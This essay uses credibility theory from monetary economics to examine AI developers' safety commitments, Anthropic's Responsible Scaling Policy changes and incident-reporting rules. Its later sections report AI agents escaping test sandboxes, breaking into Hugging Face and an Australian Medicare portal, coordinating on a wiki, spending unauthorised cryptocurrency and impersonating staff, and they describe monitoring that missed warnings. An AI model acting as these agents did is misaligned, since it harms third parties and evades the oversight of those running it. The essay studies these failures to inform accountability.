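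Wilkins, whom Bailey thanked for comments on his speech, agrees that monetary policy cannot work without a stable financial system, but she maintains that the two frameworks "need to be distinguished in design and communication". Kroszner describes an episode that supports her view. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England was about to sell government bonds as part of its monetary policy when the bond market seized up. The Bank postponed the sales and bought bonds instead, which could have looked like a retreat on inflation. It said the purchases were temporary and for financial stability, and it was selling bonds again less than a month later. Kroszner sits on the Bank's stability committee, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone could check that the purchases had ended as promised.

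### What carries over to AI safety

Much of Bailey's account would also apply to a frontier AI developer. Each of the developer's precautions can look unnecessary on its own, and delay becomes harder to defend with every year that passes without a serious incident. AI may be worse placed than finance in one respect, because Minsky's cycle starts with a crisis bad enough to make people accept strict rules, and AI has not yet had a comparable disaster.

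A developer that designs its own safety tests and decides whether its model has passed is like a bank that supervises itself, unless outside auditors have a say.

The largest difference between financial stability and AI safety is the historical record. About 19% of the national banks that existed in the United States between 1863 and 1934 failed, as did 13% of commercial banks between 1935 and 2023. These failures left accounts that people can study. Regulators can also estimate the damage they are trying to prevent. Bank of England analysis cited by Benjamin puts the average cost of a financial crisis at around 43% of a year's GDP. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can use past cases to check whether a model's results on a safety test predict one.

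Correia and colleagues find that banks that fail in major crises show much the same weaknesses beforehand as banks that fail in quiet times, so we can learn about the worst bank failures from ordinary ones. Smaller AI failures do happen, but nobody knows whether the worst ones would come from the same weaknesses.

Financial supervisors face a version of this problem. On the day of his April speech, Bailey said central banks and regulators must quickly understand a new Anthropic model that could pose major cybersecurity dangers, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Schuermann lists cyberattacks and "AI gone amok" among the shocks that stress tests seldom include. He recommends reverse stress tests, in which a bank starts from a large loss and works out what could plausibly cause it. AI developers could start from a catastrophe and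 do the same, since the method needs no past examples. It can reveal dangers nobody had considered, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

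## The case that reputation already disciplines AI developers

Nobody can check an AI safety test against past catastrophes, but some people inside AI companies think that reputation still makes developers more careful. In their view, a developer that sets a public goal will work hard to meet it, even if outsiders cannot tell how much safer its models have become.

Holden Karnofsky has made the most detailed version of this argument. In 2023 he worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, on the kind of if-then policy that several developers later adopted. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led a rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He defended the new version at length when Anthropic published it in February 2026.

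### Goals that are embarrassing to miss

Karnofsky thought a safety framework was strong enough if a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it had publicly associated with safe development. He never thought the framework had to bind the company absolutely.

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Anthropic's policy required it to make jailbreaks difficult for people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Its researchers built classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into every product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and get partner companies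 to follow the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities. He believes the work would have stalled somewhere if everyone had not known that the company had publicly declared the goal.

He gives a smaller example. In May 2025, Anthropic put these stricter safeguards into effect and published a report on why it thought they were adequate. When staff later proposed loosening a safeguard, a colleague would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

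Karnofsky is an insider defending a policy he helped to write, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. But he also reports disappointments. He is unsure whether preventing jailbreaks deserved so much effort, and he worries that the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its model weights and neglect duller security work that would have guarded against more kinds of attack.

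He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In Barro and Gordon's model, too, a modest promise can be credible even when a perfect one is not.

Anthropic now publishes goals of this kind in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but it had expressed only moderate confidence beforehand that it would succeed.

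Karnofsky also expects developers to put pressure on one another. If several publish reports on the risks of their models, readers can compare the reports, and a company with a thin report will look bad beside a company with a good one. He accepts that this pressure will depend on how much people worry about AI. He also doubts that a policy like this would lead any frontier developer to pause for long on its own, so even he does not expect reputation to support the most expensive promise a developer can make.

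### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its existing models at level 2 and reserved level 3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

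Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would have to make the model's weights hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal. It could release the model only if thorough testing by experts found no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic could build models faster than it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release.

To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk.

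Anthropic said from the start that its policy would change over time, but it gave the pause great prominence. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

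By then Anthropic had already loosened some of the details. The second version of its policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, provided that it acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records two further changes in 2025. In March the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month that its level 3 safeguards took effect, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, so they made little difference to the risk. That may be true, but a company that was unable to meet the standard in time could have said the same.

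Anthropic has also admitted to small breaches. In a 2024 review that remains on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it reported finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the lapses themselves.

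### What changed in version 3.0

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations alone.

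It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model (one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one), it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

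Besides the Roadmap, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report, with some redactions, every three to six months on the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead with them. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in certain cases outside experts must review the reports.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement the same day. The company said it had hoped governments would act as AI became more dangerous, but political attention had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that some of the safeguards it would eventually need were probably beyond any single company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but it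 said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the world might become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had known about this problem in 2023, when it wrote the footnote about other companies' models. The change since then was that the expensive requirements were getting closer.

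Anthropic softened the tone in version 3.4, from July 2026, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. But it could consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its word.

### The grey zone

An if-then commitment works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met, and Anthropic found that it often could not. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky calls the range in which nobody can show that risk is either low or high the "grey zone", and he expects developers to spend a long time in it.

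A test for dangerous models stops being useful once most harmless models pass it too. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous models pass a biology test 95% of the time and harmless ones pass it 10% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to about 90%. But as models in general learn more biology, harmless ones may start to pass 80% of the time, and a pass would raise the chance only from 50% to 54%.

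The grey zone is therefore also a problem of unobservable outcomes. In Canzoneri's model, the central bank at least has its own forecast, and everyone later sees the inflation rate. An AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is, and this may never become clear unless someone uses the model in an attack. A developer and its critics could read the same test results, disagree about whether a promise to pause applies, and still disagree years later.

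The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to reach convenient conclusions, because finding that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds would probably have forced it to stop or slow down for a long time. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. He argues that Anthropic can be more honest about danger now that an honest answer has milder consequences for the company. This is plausible, but the change also lets Anthropic report a serious danger without having promised to do much about it.

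He also thinks a pause by one developer alone in the grey zone would fail as a warning. Without compelling evidence of danger, the developer would look alarmist, and its rivals would see an opportunity.

In February 2026, outsiders saw Anthropic change the text of a policy, but they did not see a change in risk. Anthropic made the change before reaching the levels where the old promise would have been hardest to keep, and no accident or newly dangerous release accompanied it. The episode can show how people respond when a developer openly withdraws a promise, but not whether they would notice if a developer kept the promise on paper and quietly weakened its safeguards.

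### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Two of the most persistent critics of the change are Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. They complain that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause and that the company had benefited from it. Neither argues that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the promise.

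Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied to keep from following the Sirens. He says this made it more acceptable for people worried about AI to work there and helped the company deflect criticism. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that Anthropic used the policy to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider binding rules.

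Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, disputes some of this but accepts that the company and many of its staff, including himself, made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also thinks the policy played some part in recruitment.

If so, this is close to Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Anthropic had already gained from people's trust by the time it reconsidered, though everyone may have been sincere at the start.

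Mowshowitz says that he and many others had understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, they were told that it had never promised not to. He sees this as part of a pattern and now treats anything Anthropic calls a commitment as a statement of what it intends.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but points out the company had always been free to revise the policy. METR's original 2023 proposal also allowed a developer to continue if reckless rivals made stopping pointless, as long as it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky had pressed for the rewrite for about a year, so he rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes. He thinks waiting until the old promise became inconvenient would have set a worse example.

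He mainly argues that nobody can write good rules for a technology that changes this fast. A rigid promise may later require something useless or even harmful, and if people treat every loosening as dishonourable, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. He wants outsiders to judge each revision on its merits.

But outsiders often cannot do so, because they do not know how close Anthropic's models were to its thresholds or what the missing safeguards would have cost.

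Karnofsky may well be right that the old policy was badly designed. Mowshowitz can accept that and still maintain that breaking a promise should be penalized. Green and Porter's model gives this position some support, because the cartel in it has to punish low prices even when nobody has cheated. Mowshowitz makes much the same point when he says that people's anger was the mechanism that enforced the policy.

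Karnofsky's own position also contains a tension, because he relies on embarrassment to make Anthropic meet its public goals but does not want people to assume that withdrawing a commitment is shameful. If a company could drop any goal without embarrassment, it could avoid the embarrassment of missing one by dropping it first. Anthropic partly recognises this, since it says it will try not to weaken its Roadmap goals simply because it cannot meet them.

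### Sixteen companies and the White House

One company's experience is weak evidence of whether developers in general keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examines 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments of 2023. It turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looks for answers in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the full team of four settled the disagreements.

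OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last at 13%. The average was 53%. These scores describe the companies as they were two years ago. A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence of it scored zero on that promise.

| What companies promised to do | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
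|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from their own staff | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises they could keep by publishing something, especially something they would want customers to read. The researchers observe that the market already rewards companies for reporting what their models can do. By contrast, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have had good security and kept quiet about it, since publishing every detail would help attackers. But an outsider could not distinguish them from companies that had done nothing.

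Even a high score could mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate sound or images. Some promises were also too vague to break. For example, Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

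The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the rest. This gap fits the idea that companies take more care of their reputations when they attract more attention. But the members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. The scores cannot show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody measured what the companies would have done without them.

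### Who could make a breach costly

When a central bank breaks a promise to keep inflation low, people automatically punish it by raising their inflation forecasts. An AI developer that weakens a safety promise loses something only if customers, staff, investors or governments choose to act, and these groups may not bear much of the risk themselves.

Customers have the least reason to act, because switching to another developer would not protect them from the worst dangers. No public evidence seems to show whether customers left because of the February rewrite. Anthropic's revenue could not settle the question, because customers who trusted the company less might have stayed for the quality of its models.

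Employees know more than customers and are harder to replace, and some joined Anthropic because of its promises. A few responded publicly to the new policy. Thomas wrote that he felt something like grief for the spirit of the original, though he thought the new version was better. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be, but argued that the new commitments had some force. Both were still at the company and willing to speak, so they may not represent their colleagues. Habryka also notes that senior staff have become extremely rich, which gives them a strong reason not to damage the company.

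Anthropic has since reduced what many of its staff can see. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would receive the full Risk Reports, so they could object if the public version left out something important. Under version 3.4, the company guarantees the full text to only 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. It says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That concern is reasonable, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading report.

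The best evidence about investors comes from a later event. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors at least did not punish the company for caution. But share prices move for many reasons, and one rise does not show that investors value safety, or how they reacted in February.

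The pause challenges critics who thought Anthropic would no longer stop for anything. After the February rewrite, Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period and made a significant sacrifice to do so. Whether this pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts and what Anthropic gives up. If investors are right that it will cost the company little, caution may be good business, but the pause is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when caution is expensive.

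Anthropic has also paused less than it once promised to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. But he rejects a pause in AI development itself as "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow down. He called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

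People concerned with AI safety have reacted most clearly. Nolan describes mounting criticism of Anthropic from a community it once counted as its closest ally. These critics care about the risk, but they buy few of Anthropic's products and own little of the company, so they can hurt it mostly by persuading others, such as potential recruits or legislators.

Governments can do far more. Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer that fails to publish one may now be breaking the law. But Karnofsky says no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in defined circumstances, so a developer can still weaken most of what it publishes.

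The US government has also acted against Anthropic directly. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) includes a timeline of the company's first half of 2026 that ends in June with a "White House shutdown". A government can clearly do serious harm to a developer, but no evidence links that action to the February rewrite.

### When voluntary commitments work

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied how much it matters whether someone can punish developers for breaking a safety commitment. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. Each can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. A winner that skipped them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

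Let s be the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one, and p the chance that carelessness ends in disaster. When the prize is large, the two developers do better together by being careful if

p > 1 − 1/s,

but carefulness spreads without any help only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If a careless developer moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, both developers would gain if both were careful, but competition makes them careless.

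Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to taking precautions. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it suffers a penalty that slows it down. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the penalty. Developers in the middle range then skip precautions much less often. Developers that never commit face no penalty, so the arrangement does not hold back fast development where the risk is low enough to justify it.

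The result depends on the penalty being effective. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some developers commit and then cheat. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might be a better punishment. Reputational damage would require other people to learn of the breach, whereas in the model the other developer always sees it. The model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

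It does offer some support for the form of Anthropic's new promises. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers are careful only if the other developer commits too, and they punish the other developer if it cheats. Anthropic's second remaining promise to delay also depends on what its competitors do. But no rival or institution has committed to penalising Anthropic if it breaks that promise. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors have met the condition, and outsiders will usually know even less.

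## The case that outsiders see too little of AI safety failures

The opposing view is that outsiders learn too little about AI developers' failures for reputation to discipline the developers. They hear about only some failures, usually months late, and the developer often decides what they hear. The events of 2026 are the best evidence for this view.

### How the failures of mid-2026 came to light

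In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had gone to law enforcement and did not know whose model was behind the attack.

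OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, and the statement also credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack. But readers had no way of knowing that OpenAI's alarm came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

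OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outsiders learned of these warnings only in late August, when OpenAI published a technical report.

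OpenAI did let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices on events between 26 June and 13 July. But the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They could therefore report on the agents' actions, but not on most of the company's.

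A second episode had begun earlier and took longer to become public. From 24 May, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on outside websites, nearly all of them on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a moderator noticed in June and started deleting the posts. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day. The public heard about it on 4 September, from outside researchers who had reconstructed the deleted pages.

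OpenAI confirmed the episode a day later. Its leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said it had regarded the posts as a research finding about model behavior, like others it had already published, not as a security incident.

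In the third case, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

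Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after the email. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The portal held only aggregate figures, and a minister said the information was not particularly sensitive. But Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach, so the government knew only what OpenAI eventually chose to tell it.

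### Nineteen cases on a company's own page

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misalignment, in which a model ignores its instructions or does things its developer did not authorise. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. In one, a model being tested on 26 June spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in October. By then OpenAI had a new flagship model, so people had decided whether to rely on the older family without knowing about the case.

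| Incident | Who noticed first | Who told the public | Time from the event to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| German wiki | A moderator of the wiki | Outside researchers | 103 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI | OpenAI | About 16 weeks |

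Delays of three or four months are short compared with the multi-year delays that greatly weakened promises in Barro and Gordon's model. But frontier developers may release several models a year, so a developer may have moved on to its next model before anyone responds.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay, because even a candid company cannot report failures it has not noticed. OpenAI added four cases in the week of Forlini's article, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. In another case, a model took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the automated system that graded the model's work did not consistently treat this as a problem.

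OpenAI has since promised to be quicker. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case. The company will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It listed one incident from 6 October within ten days, which suggests that the procedure can work. But complex cases that involve third parties, as the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches did, will generally take longer. OpenAI also decides which cases qualify, and an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders within the company.

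Other developers have published less. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* named several that had reported no such escapes, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and warned that they might still have had some. Meta soon disclosed a case. Developers may tell one another more than they tell the public, since Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear how they have used the agreement.

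### What the law makes developers report

California was the first US state to require incident reports from frontier developers. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public, within 15 days of discovering it.

At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for an incident under the law. According to Mission Local and KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone, cause catastrophic harm, or involve dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt in the breach, the damage was far from catastrophic, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation.

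Lawmakers narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the change, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable aim, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But the narrower duty did not cover an episode that OpenAI itself called a "warning shot" for the world.

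New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill covered events that had only the potential to cause serious harm. The final act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", so its shorter deadline may lead to faster reports but not many more of them.

Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities.

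| Rules | Deadline | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception outside an evaluation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
| EU code of practice | 15 days | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

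OpenAI did notify the EU about Hugging Face, but the German wiki is a harder case. As The Next Web points out, thousands of posts on an abandoned website are neither a serious breach nor a serious harm. Yet the posts showed that agents were coordinating when they should have been working separately.

The Californian and European deadlines run from the day the developer finds out. If a five-day limit of this kind had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, more than three weeks before it sent its email but still two months after the event. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may never trigger the deadline. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through its records, so a rule that punishes late reports without requiring developers to search could discourage that kind of review.

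OpenAI's leaders opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, but the company now wants SB 53 to cover more. It proposes that developers monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would cover the Hugging Face case, but probably not the wiki case, since anyone could post on the wiki.

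### Why near-misses matter so much

The most direct response to these gaps is Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The brief observes that the public heard about recent incidents through independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI developers themselves. It concludes that existing rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently, or passes on the lessons.

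Kara's first recommendation is to make developers report near-misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near-misses.

An invented example shows how much outsiders could learn from reports of near-misses. Earlier, ten years without a serious failure raised the chance that a developer was careful only from 50% to 55%. Suppose a careful developer averages one near-miss every two years, a careless one averages three a year, and both report all of them. A single year without a report then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to about 92%, while a year with three reports lowers it from 50% to about 5%.

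As with other small failures, this helps only if the near-misses come from the same carelessness that could cause a disaster.

The brief would also extend the rules to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This matters because the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both involved internal models running without the usual safeguards. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. But a developer can write such an assessment without mentioning incidents that have already happened.

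Some of Kara's other proposals concern evidence. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and tracing an agent to its owner, which Hugging Face could not do, would have to become easier. Independent bodies would investigate the most serious incidents and near-misses. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that the repairs had been made, and other developers would learn what went wrong.

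Kara also suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the consequences of a failure if it reports the failure early and candidly. A safe harbour can strengthen enforcement even though it reduces the penalty for carelessness. If it halves the penalty but raises the chance that anyone learns of a breach from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty goes up by half. The details would matter a lot, because a developer should not be able to escape responsibility for a reckless decision just by being the first to report it.

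### The disclosure trap

Without some such protection, a company that discloses its failures can attract legal trouble and bad press. After the Hugging Face breach, the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence. An Australian inquiry will consider whether the company could face criminal charges over Medicare. Some of this would have happened however little OpenAI had said, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. But OpenAI also published cases that nobody else knew about, and newspapers covered those too. A rival that had the same problems but published no list of them would have drawn less attention that autumn.

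In the disclosure trap, a candid developer looks worse than a silent one, so a count of reported incidents may measure openness more than danger. In the near-miss example, suppose the careless developer reports only one near-miss in six. It then publishes one report every two years on average, as the careful developer does, and outsiders can't use the reports to tell the two apart. If it reports none, it will look better than the careful developer. After a year without reports from the careless developer, an outsider who assumes that everyone reports everything would put the chance that it is careful at 92%. If the careful developer honestly reported two near-misses in a year, the same outsider would put the chance that it is careful at only 25%.

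In principle, honest developers would gain by publishing if outsiders assumed the worst about any developer that stayed silent, but outsiders can do this only when they are fairly sure that the silent developer has something to report. In July, nobody could tell whether xAI had suffered no escapes, had hidden some, or had failed to notice them.

*Promoting a Reputation for Quality* (Hauser, 2016) extends Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, in which customers learn about a firm's quality only from failures, by letting the firm pay to suppress bad news. The firm can then protect a good reputation either by making a better product or by hiding the failures of a bad one. Unless quality is sufficiently cheaper than censorship, the firm never invests in quality. Hauser's examples are oil and cigarette companies, which spent heavily on undermining research into the harm their products did.

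Hiding only some failures can still greatly weaken a firm's incentive to spend on quality. By Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's formula, a fully trusted firm would spend up to 45% of its revenue on quality if bad products failed once in ten years. If it could hide four out of five failures at no cost, customers would see one failure in fifty years, and it would spend at most 15%. An AI developer may even save money by hiding failures, since it can do so by monitoring its models less closely.

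Hauser's firm would be better off if it could commit never to conceal failures. Customers understand its incentives, so they don't believe that it invests, and its good reputation fades even if they see no failures. The firm may even gain if somebody makes concealment more expensive. Hauser offers this as a reason why a firm might hire outsiders to monitor it. It might also explain why OpenAI is asking for a stricter law, although OpenAI is under investigation in several places and so has other reasons to cooperate.

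The trap also makes industry-wide counts hard to interpret. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which shows documented AI incidents rising from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Wray takes this 55% rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. That may be right, but the total would also rise if more people used the same systems, journalists paid more attention, or companies became more honest. If AI use grew by more than 55%, incidents became rarer relative to use. A fall in the count would be no easier to interpret, because developers could cause one by disclosing less.

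### When someone else holds the evidence

One reply is that companies sometimes publish their failures when no law requires it. Neely (2026) describes a good example in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. In October, Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break in and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice.

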